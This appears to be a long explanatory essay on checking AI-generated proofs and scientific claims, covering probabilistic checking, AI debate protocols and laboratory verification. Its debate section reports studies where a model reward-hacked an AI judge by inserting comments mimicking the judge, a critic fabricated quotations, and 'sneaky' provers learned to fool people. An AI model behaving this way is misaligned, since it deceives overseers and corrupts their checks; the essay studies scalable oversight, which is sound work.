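OpenAI has started to organise its releases in this way. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to form groups to work on understanding three new results, including a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves.

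*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2024) describes an oracle, imagined by the philosopher Yehuda Rav, that could determine whether any mathematical claim was true. Rav thought it would doom mathematics, because mathematicians develop new concepts and methods while searching for proofs, and they would lose their reason to search. Weatherall and Wolfson argue that a formally correct proof may have no value as knowledge, for instance if the theorem is trivial or unconnected to anything mathematicians care about.

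These arguments apply less well to the Riemann proof. Alpöge's code contains methods that others can extract and reuse, as Axiom Math has already done, whereas an oracle gives only an answer. Mathematicians have also cared about the theorem since 1859. Rav's concern is more plausible for the hundreds of less famous problems in OpenAI's October release, because a student may not want to spend years developing a theory around a question that already has an answer.

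Whether machine-accepted proofs will also be explained therefore depends on whether enough people are willing to explain them. Tao notes that mathematicians get less credit for refereeing than for finding proofs, and he wants the profession to reward explanation more and being first less. Bastounis and colleagues quote a declaration, initiated by 25 Fields medallists in September 2026, which warns that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground". Thurston's experience with foliations supports the warning, though it is only one case. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on major AI results, but a famous result like a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would attract readers anyway. Most other results will have to compete for the same few specialists.

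AI could write many of the explanations, and Rubinstein used AI models for his guide to the Riemann proof. But such a guide is informal text, which Lean doesn't check. Bastounis and colleagues point out that a translation from Lean back into English may be unfaithful, just as a translation from English into Lean may be. Someone still has to read the guide's 265 pages and compare them with the code.

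## Can a long argument be checked without reading all of it?

For some long calculations, a checker can skip almost all of the work and still be nearly certain that the answer is right. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to do this for matrix multiplication.

Suppose someone claims that AB = C, where A, B and C are matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds's checker instead fills a column r with random zeros and ones, then calculates Br, A(Br) and Cr. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes at most a million multiplications, so one round of the test takes at most 3 million. If AB = C, then A(Br) and Cr are equal whatever r is, so if they differ, the claim is false.

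For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the claimed product C has 51 instead of 50. If r is the column (0, 1), then Br = (6, 8), A(Br) = (22, 50) and Cr = (22, 51), so the check finds the error. If r is (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the check misses it. Of the four possible columns of 0s and 1s, two reveal the error, (0, 1) and (1, 1).

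If C is wrong, A(Br) differs from Cr for at least half of the possible columns r of 0s and 1s. Suppose the wrong entry is in column j of C, and every coin toss is fixed except the jth, which sets the jth entry of r. Changing that toss from 0 to 1 changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr in the row with the wrong entry, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two outcomes. Twenty independent rounds therefore have at most a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of missing a wrong C, less than one in a million, and take at most 60 million multiplications.

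Spot-checking the entries of C would work much worse. If one entry in a million is wrong, recalculating 1,000 random entries takes a million multiplications and finds the error only once in a thousand tries. Freivalds's test does better because each number in Cr combines a whole row of C. But the checker has to toss the coins after seeing C, since someone who knew r in advance could invent a wrong C that passes.

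### Questioning a prover

In the 1980s computer scientists began to study *interactive proofs*, in which a checker asks random questions of a prover it doesn't trust. Suppose the prover claims that the values of a polynomial in 20 variables, over all 2²⁰ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1, add up to 5,000. The checker could add up the million or so values, but it is much quicker to ask the prover for the same sum with the first variable left as an unknown x, which is a polynomial s(x) in one variable. The checker confirms that s(0) + s(1) = 5,000, picks a random number r and asks the prover to show that the sum with the first variable set to r is s(r).

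If the total of 5,000 is false, s must be the wrong polynomial. If no variable appears to a power above 3, a wrong s can match the right one at no more than three values of x. So if the checker picks r from a billion possibilities, s(r) is almost certainly wrong too, and the prover must defend another false claim. After 20 rounds every variable has a value, and the checker evaluates the original polynomial once to check the last claim.

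Adi Shamir used this idea to prove that a checker with limited time can verify the answer to any question in the class *PSPACE* through an interactive proof. These are the questions that a computer can answer with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, though the computation may take exponentially long.

### Reading a proof at random places

An interactive proof needs a prover who answers questions. The *PCP theorem* (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), from the early 1990s, removes this requirement. One can rewrite any formal proof in a longer form that a checker can test by reading a small, fixed number of random places, however long the proof is. A correct proof, rewritten properly, always passes. If the statement has no proof of the original length, any supposed rewritten proof fails the test with at least a fixed probability. If that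 probability is one half, a false claim has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 independent tests.

Ordinary formal proofs can't be tested this way. A proof with a million steps may have only one wrong step, and a checker who reads three random steps will find it about three times in a million. The rewriting turns the proof into tables of polynomial values. Since two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere, a false claim leads to inconsistencies in a large share of the places a checker might look.

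Rewriting a proof in this way requires the exact rules a program would use to check each step, because the rewriting turns those rules into equations. Nobody can write such rules for a sentence like "the remaining cases are similar", which a reader has to judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that this obstacle is theoretical as well as practical. Human judgment is a *black box*, which means we can ask it questions but have no description of how it works. Both the PCP theorem and Shamir's theorem can fail for computations that consult a black box.

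Mathematicians have had little use for the PCP theorem, even for formal proofs. Someone would first have to encode the whole proof, and a proof assistant's kernel can simply check all of it instead, as several kernels did with the Riemann proof. Still, a suitably encoded version of the Fermat proof would in principle have let Buzzard check it on his own computer, so one reader went a little too far in commenting on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that Lean had made the theorem obsolete for checking proofs.

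### From 1,024 steps to one

Debate replaces the random questions with an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a form of *scalable oversight*, which refers to methods meant to let people judge AI work they could not evaluate unaided. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

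One of their examples is a dispute about how many prime numbers there are in a range. Suppose Alice checks each number from 1 to 1,024 and counts 173 primes, but Bob knows there are 172. The judge doesn't want to check all 1,024 steps, so Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. She answers 97 and 76. The judge confirms that these add up to 173, and Bob disputes the 76 because there are only 75 primes from 513 to 1,024. Alice then splits the 76 into 38 primes from 513 to 768 and 38 from 769 to 1,024, and Bob disputes the second 38.

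Each round halves the disputed range, so after ten rounds a single number is left. If Alice's mistake was to count 1,001 as prime, the debate ends at 1,001, and the judge only has to confirm that 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13. In total, the judge has done ten additions and two multiplications. An argument of a million steps would take 20 rounds, and one of a billion steps would take 30.

If both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE by debate. The result matches Shamir's, but debate needs no polynomials and can work when the judge is a person. Irving and colleagues warn that this is only an analogy for debates in ordinary language. Their proposal depends on a claim they could not prove, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They tested it in one small experiment, in which a program had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels.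 Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

The judge also has to be able to decide whether the last step is correct. Few mathematicians could decide this for the disputed step in Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture.

### When nobody can find the flaw

In the dispute about primes, Bob always knew which half contained the mistake. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe what happens when he doesn't know, and call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. An obfuscated argument is a long argument containing a flaw that its critics, and possibly its author, can't locate.

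Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number that nobody has factored. A quick test shows that it is composite, so both debaters know that it has factors. Alice claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims: that it has no factors below some number X, and that it has none above X. One of these must be false, but Bob can't say which, because anyone who could reliably pick the false one could factor RSA-2048. The debate can keep halving the range, but Bob has to guess each time, so it will almost certainly end at a number that really isn't a factor.

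A sensible judge might still side with Bob here, since factors are known to be hard to find and Bob's failure to name one means little. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by what happened when they had people debate physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied. The debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true otherwise. The debater then argues that this claim supports the wrong answer, and repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the debater has probably assumed several false claims and can use them to defend almost anything, without knowing which ones are false.

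Honest arguments could look much the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two, and each had about 30 claims when it was less than half finished. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. A dishonest critic of a sound argument can also make Bob's honest complaint, "there is a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it".

Christiano later replied to Wentworth that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, but this doesn't help if no one can point it out. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument in such cases only if a random search would find a flaw. This requires the argument to be either short or robust enough to stay correct unless many steps are wrong. Suppose a judge checks 50 random steps out of 1,000. If one wrong step is enough to ruin the argument, the judge has a 5% chance of finding it. If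 the argument fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, the judge has a more than 99% chance of finding a wrong step in a failed argument. A formal proof can be given this second kind of robustness by rewriting it as the PCP theorem describes, but nobody knows how to do the same for an argument in prose.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, Alice must write out the entire argument. Bob, a machine, reads all of it and names one step as wrong, and a human judge checks only that step. Alice could not defend the claim about RSA-2048 under this rule, because she would have to rule out far too many possible factors one by one.

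The protocol assumes that the argument is short enough for Alice to write out, that a person can judge each step, and that the debaters can predict those judgments. Under these assumptions, an honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and needs only a little more work than the argument itself requires. If people's judgments of each step are clear-cut, the number of judgments the judge has to ask for doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

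Judgments are often less clear. In one example from the paper, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because its method is flawed. She has to estimate what share of people would agree about the flaw, say three quarters. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people and rules for Alice if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate.

Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument, so the theorem uses a number K to limit their effect. If each estimate is off by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the final conclusion may shift by no more than K points. The number of human judgments needed grows with K². When every step is essential, K can be as large as the number of steps, and the method saves nothing. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 would require about 20 million human judgments of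 the one disputed step, though a better analysis could probably lower that figure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved this theorem in Lean, using different constants. They leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions, or when an AI system reaches an answer by reasoning that nobody could write out in steps a person can judge.

The judge has very little to read when the calculation is exactly defined. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a calculation made up of simple logical operations, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every operation and Bob names a wrong one. For a million operations, the judge needs about 20 bits to identify the one Bob named and three more for its two inputs and its output, 23 in all. For a billion operations, the total is 33. These figures are for debaters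 with unlimited computing power, so they don't show whether a real critic could find the error.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Writing out the whole argument gives up the main attraction of the 2018 protocol, which was that debaters could examine one part and leave the rest unwritten. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to keep this advantage by asking Bob only to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, which is easier than finding the flaw.

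Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 has no factors. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false but not which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice must then pick a range and say whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick one of the nine ranges without a factor, where Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. Her reward is proportional to Bob's error, so she has little to gain. Under the 2018 protocol, she would probably have won.

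If Alice is honest and knows the truth about every part, she can show where Bob's estimates are wrong. Suppose Bob gives a low probability to a true claim. He must then either keep giving low probabilities to the claims that support it, until the debate reaches one that a person can judge, or contradict an earlier estimate. Alice earns a reward in either case, and the rewards increase each round so that this one outweighs any earlier losses.

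But Bob could also cheat by spreading a large error over many parts, lowering each estimate so slightly that Alice gains almost nothing by objecting. To prevent this, the protocol requires a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and each of the 40 has a 5% chance of being wrong. At least ten of them would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and the chance of that is at most 20%, even if the errors are related in the worst possible way. But if an argument needs all 40 of its steps to be right, a 5% chance of error in each could make it certain that at least one is wrong.

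Most mathematical proofs are chains of this second kind, so the protocol is better suited to evidence from many studies than to a long proof. Its designers suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. The protocol rejects an argument that isn't stable, even if it is correct.

Bob can avoid losing to a dishonest Alice with what the paper describes as comparable computing effort, but that depends on how finely Alice divides each claim. The bound on Bob's effort contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him needs the right answers, which would take an infeasible amount of computing to find.

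An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they are now co-authors. The corrected theorem shows that if training reaches an equilibrium of the game, Alice will answer almost all questions correctly, but it does not show that the judge will be right in every debate. Nobody has proved that training a language model would reach such an equilibrium, or worked out which real questions have stable arguments. The paper also leaves open how to deal with systematic human errors and with debaters who hide information in the parts of an argument.

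### Experiments with AI debaters

A model trained to score well with an AI judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as could happen with DeepSeek's reviewer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a critic prevents this. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used the known answers only to measure the results.

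Without a critic, the model soon learned to deceive the judge by adding comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's own responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were correct.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed about as reliable as it had been at the start. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the true answers. The critic raised the peak only slightly, but accuracy then stayed near that peak, whereas it fell without a critic. This is useful because someone who doesn't know the answers can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't tell when to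 stop training.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so the researchers limited it to 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply did make the judge more reliable. The judge also had an easier job than a referee, because it could solve about two thirds of the problems alone and only had to decide whether the final answer was right.

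Adding a critic doesn't always help the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which involve finding the rule behind a pattern of coloured squares. They compared debate with a version in which the solver defended its answer without a critic. The table shows how many points debate added to the judge's score, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights recognising right and wrong answers equally.

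| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) |

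Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critique. In the two pairs without a clear gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critique. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and that further rounds made no measurable difference. That may be because these solutions were short enough for the judge to examine whole, whereas in the theory, extra rounds matter most when the argument is too long to read.

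Debates between AI systems can also help people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes five experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a conversation with one AI advocate made no significant difference. The improvement is encouraging, but with about 100 people per experiment, 57.6% is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3%.

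The same study had mixed results with AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Each debate had six statements of at most 100 words, so the study tested whether people can judge a short exchange. It did not test whether debaters can narrow a thousand-step argument down to a single step.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

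Researchers can train a model to write arguments that are easier to check, instead of letting the checker read less. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI found that a model trained only to get the right answers to school-level mathematics problems wrote solutions that people had trouble checking.

They therefore trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger model to write solutions that would convince it. The larger model was rewarded for convincing the verifier of correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process. As training went on, people working under time pressure got better at judging the helpful solutions, even though the training had used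 only the verifier's verdicts. But they got worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the training had also made the larger model better at fooling people.

The model trained for checkability reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for one trained only on correctness, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee tried to avoid it by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite the solution with the same final answer so that a small verifier can check it.

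In Kim and Lee's test on similar problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions got 56.9% right. Their version of the earlier method got 22.3%, though they note that it had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the gap. They used small, old models (Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and a verifier with 1.5 billion). The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, including when the answer was wrong, but that doesn't show it kept the solver's reasoning. The translations became shorter and better organised during training, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check.

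## How are AI discoveries in the natural sciences checked?

Debate judges and proof assistants check arguments, but a claim about nature also has to match what people observe. Few such claims come with a certificate like the factors of RSA-896. If an AI system predicts that a drug slows a disease, someone has to run an experiment to test this, and experiments can give wrong results.

As with AI-written proofs, false positives can outnumber real successes when few of the candidates are right. Suppose 10 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and a laboratory's test passes 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. About 8 true hypotheses and 50 false ones will pass. Repeating the test on these 58 would leave about 6 true hypotheses and 2 or 3 false ones, unless a contaminated chemical or a badly calibrated instrument produces the same false result every time.

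An experiment also relies on assumptions about the equipment, the sample and anything else that could affect the result. A prediction may fail because one of these assumptions is wrong, and when it succeeds, a different theory may predict the same outcome. How much these problems matter depends largely on how soon, cheaply and directly people can test the claim.

### Hurricane forecasts

A hurricane forecast is one of the easiest empirical claims to check. It gives a position and a wind speed for a particular time, and within days forecasters can measure how far off it was. The US National Hurricane Center reviews each storm after the season and scores both its own forecasts and the models it used, as Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025) describe in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*. Forecasts are scored against an estimate of the storm's true position, but the estimate is a good one.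 According to the Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025*, replacing real-time positions with carefully reviewed ones usually makes little difference to a season's average errors.

Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a model trained on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. Its three-day forecasts for storms from 2023 and 2024 were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Tests on past storms are weaker evidence than live forecasts because developers already know the outcomes and can choose the version of a model that happens to fit them.

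The model's live forecasts have also been good. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports scores for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. The model predicted storms' paths better than the Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. It predicted storm strength about as well as the official forecasts, but a method that combines and corrects several models did better. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first forecast a path towards Louisiana.

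A single storm is weak evidence of a model's accuracy, and even a whole season is a small sample. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) lists only 13 tropical storms and five hurricanes in the 2025 Atlantic season. Each storm has many forecasts, but they tend to share the same errors. The evidence for the model is convincing mainly because the model also beat the official track forecasts at most lead times in 2025.

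Quick scoring also exposes failures. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storms' paths well in 2025, but its forecasts of their strength were less accurate than simple averages of past storms. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut this error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms. Lowry advises caution until the correction has worked in live forecasts.

Probability forecasts take longer to check. Google DeepMind's model now produces 1,000 scenarios for each storm. If 100 of them bring hurricane-force winds to a town, the forecast is a 10% chance, and no single outcome can prove it wrong. People have to collect many such forecasts and count how often the winds occur. With 100 independent 10% forecasts, they should occur about 10 times, but 7 or 13 would not be surprising, so a true rate of 15% could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 forecasts, the two rates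 would give about 100 and 150 occurrences, which are easy to tell apart.

Nobody fully understands why the model is so accurate. Its grid is about 100 times coarser than those of traditional models, although forecasters had thought that predicting a storm's strength required very fine detail. They can use the model without an explanation, much as anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, without knowing how they were found. But a correct factorization stays correct, while the model's past scores are a good guide to each new forecast only if future storms behave like past ones. Without an explanation, it is harder to predict when the model will fail.

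### From antibodies to treatments

A designed molecule takes longer to test than a forecast because someone has to make it first. In *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), the company Chai Discovery tested Chai-2, an AI model that designs antibodies, which are proteins that bind to a specific target. The model proposed up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets, and laboratory staff made them and measured whether they bound. The process took less than two weeks. About 16% of the designs bound to their target, and half of the targets had at least one design that bound.

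The success rate largely determines the cost, since the laboratory has to make and test every design. At a 16% success rate, it needs about six designs for each success. Chai Discovery says this rate is more than 100 times that of earlier computational methods, which implies that those methods needed more than 600 designs for each success. The whole experiment required at most 1,040 designs.

The model must have done much better on some targets than on others. If each design had independently had the average 16% chance of working, all 20 designs would have failed for only about 3% of targets, but they failed for half. Failing to find an antibody with 20 designs doesn't show that none exists.

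Binding is only a first step towards a medicine. FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, built an AI system called Robin, which proposed a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that can lead to blindness. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Robin did in hours what would normally take a team weeks or months of reading and data analysis. Human scientists then tested its suggestions on retinal cells. The candidate, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, helped the cells take up debris.

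The experiment supports the claim that ripasudil affects these cells. To conclude that it would preserve patients' sight, one also has to assume that poor uptake of debris contributes to the disease, that the drug reaches the right cells in the eye and that the effect is large enough to matter. Only a clinical trial can test all this together, and the disease usually develops over years. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could help find suitable patients, which would shorten recruitment, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether patients lost their sight.

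### The A-Lab's 41 materials

Chemists who make a new material also have to work out what they have made. In November 2023, Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. Software chose the ingredients and heating conditions, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products. In 17 days, the A-Lab tried to make 58 compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. The paper reported 41 successes (71%) and described the compounds as novel.

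The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays in particular directions, which produces a pattern of peaks, and the software compared this pattern with the one expected for the target compound. But different compounds can have very similar patterns. For example, a target might contain two metals, each in its own fixed positions. If the metals in the sample instead share those positions at random, the strongest peaks may hardly change, and only some weak ones disappear. Software that relies mainly on the strong peaks could report the predicted compound when the sample is a disordered one that chemists have known for decades.

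Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues examined each product in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. The diffraction data did not support some of the identifications, and many of the supposedly new compounds were probably disordered compounds that were already known. Ceder replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the diffraction data better.

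The critics could reanalyse the A-Lab's published data without repeating the syntheses. They objected to how the products were identified and to the claim that they were new, which depends on what other chemists have already made. The lab's robots may have worked exactly as intended. The critics called for more reliable automatic analysis of diffraction data and for predictions that allow for disorder.

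Autonomous laboratories are still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and work with animals is much harder to automate, according to James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford (Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). They can also be prohibitively expensive. The A-Lab dispute suggests that a laboratory can automate its experiments before it can reliably automate their interpretation.

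### Theories that fit the data

A theory can fit all the available data and still be wrong. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 interview *Terence Tao*, Tao compares two laws that astronomers based on the same six planets. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Johann Bode later promoted a formula for the distances themselves. With the Earth's distance set to 1, the formula gives 0.4 for Mercury, then 0.4 + 0.3 × 1, 0.4 + 0.3 × 2, 0.4 + 0.3 × 4 and so on for the planets beyond it. It fitted the known planets well, but it also predicted one between Mars and Jupiter, where nobody had seen any.

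The table compares both laws with three bodies that astronomers found later. Kepler's law gives the period in years from the actual distance.

| Body | Year found | Distance by Bode's law | Actual distance | Period by Kepler's law | Actual period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus | 1781 | 19.6 | 19.2 | 84 | 84 |
| Ceres | 1801 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Neptune | 1846 | 38.8 | 30.1 | 165 | 165 |

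By 1801, Kepler's and Bode's laws had both passed two new tests, and Bode's had predicted an object in the gap where Ceres was found. But Neptune, discovered later, did not fit Bode's law, which Tao considers a numerical fluke. He thinks Kepler was lucky to get the right law from so few planets.

Isaac Newton's theory of gravity explained Kepler's laws and allowed a more direct test. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon's acceleration towards the Earth should be 1/60², or 1/3,600, of the apple's. The apple accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, so the Moon should accelerate at about 0.0027 metres per second squared. The size and period of the Moon's orbit give the same figure.

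The idea that the Earth goes round the Sun took much longer to confirm. Aristarchus proposed it in the third century BC. Critics objected that if the Earth moved, nearby stars should seem to shift over the year, and nobody saw any shift. The only other explanation was that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible, which turned out to be correct.

When Nicolaus Copernicus revived the Sun-centred theory in 1543, he assumed circular orbits. Tao notes that Copernicus's theory was simpler than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one but less accurate, because astronomers had been refining Ptolemy's for more than a thousand years. Someone who judged the two theories only by their predictions would have chosen the wrong one. Kepler later made the Sun-centred theory more accurate with elliptical orbits, which he worked out from Tycho Brahe's data, ten times as precise as any before.

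Even Brahe's measurements, accurate to about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree), were far too coarse to show the stars shifting. When Friedrich Bessel first measured a star's shift in 1838, it was about a third of an arcsecond, nearly 200 times smaller. Most astronomers had accepted the theory long before then because of Newton's physics and other observations, but they didn't have instruments good enough for this test until almost 300 years after Copernicus.

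People can also be slow to recognise that an idea is useful, and proving theorems about it doesn't show that it's worth studying. In Patel's 2026 interview *Grant Sanderson*, Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, describes the origins of group theory, the study of symmetry. Joseph-Louis Lagrange suspected in the 18th century that symmetry was the key to solving polynomial equations. Évariste Galois developed the idea as a young man, but the mathematicians of his day rejected his papers. About 40 years after his death, Camille Jordan turned the idea into something like modern group theory, and in the 20th century physicists used it to predict quarks.

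These cases show that accuracy alone is a poor test of a new theory, but they don't justify accepting every AI-generated theory that fits badly at first. We remember Copernicus because he turned out to be largely right. Most simple theories that disagree with the data are probably wrong, as one of Kepler's was. He first tried to explain the planets' distances by fitting cubes and other regular solids between their orbits, but this scheme disagreed with Brahe's data by around 10%, and his adjustments didn't remove the mismatch.

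### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

Kepler spent years working through ideas that an AI system could now produce in an afternoon. Tao told Patel that AI has made ideas almost effortless to generate, so the hard part is now testing and evaluating them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in a survey of 637 US and UK scientists. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

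The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. For someone who saved seven hours, that would be more than an hour and three quarters.

Hall points out that the survey's researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The answers are also the scientists' own estimates. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not examined the quality of the untested hypotheses, though he suspected that many were worth considering. If most were poor, leaving them untested would be a much smaller loss.

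How AI output is checked depends on the field. Mathematicians and computer scientists review a proof or a program. In laboratory sciences, Gamble writes, checking the model's output means running the experiment. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* credits Lean with removing a critical bottleneck in mathematics, and argues that other sciences will speed up only if they can remove their own bottlenecks. Until then, the paper suggests, experienced scientists could help by discarding weak proposals before they reach a laboratory.

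A longer proof usually takes people longer to check because they have more steps to read. The length of an empirical claim has much less effect on how long it takes to check. "This drug prevents blindness" is four words long but takes years to test. A computer can score thousands of detailed hurricane forecasts as soon as the season ends. The antibody designs were easy to check because a laboratory could measure binding directly, and slightly longer designs would have been about as easy.

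Scientists can sometimes judge a hypothesis without running a new experiment. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited scientists to evaluate hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own preprints, 121,640 in all. These scientists may already have data that bear on a hypothesis, or know why it would fail. But this kind of check works only for questions that someone has already studied, and the scientists' judgment can be wrong.

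### What referees can see

Referees read the papers submitted to a journal, but journals rarely repeat the experiments they publish. A referee can in principle check every step of a complete proof by reading it, but a made-up measurement can look exactly like a real one.

Referees also miss errors that are visible in a paper. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each of several papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors in the first paper, and training made little difference to their later reviews. People had written these papers, so the result is only a baseline for AI-written ones.

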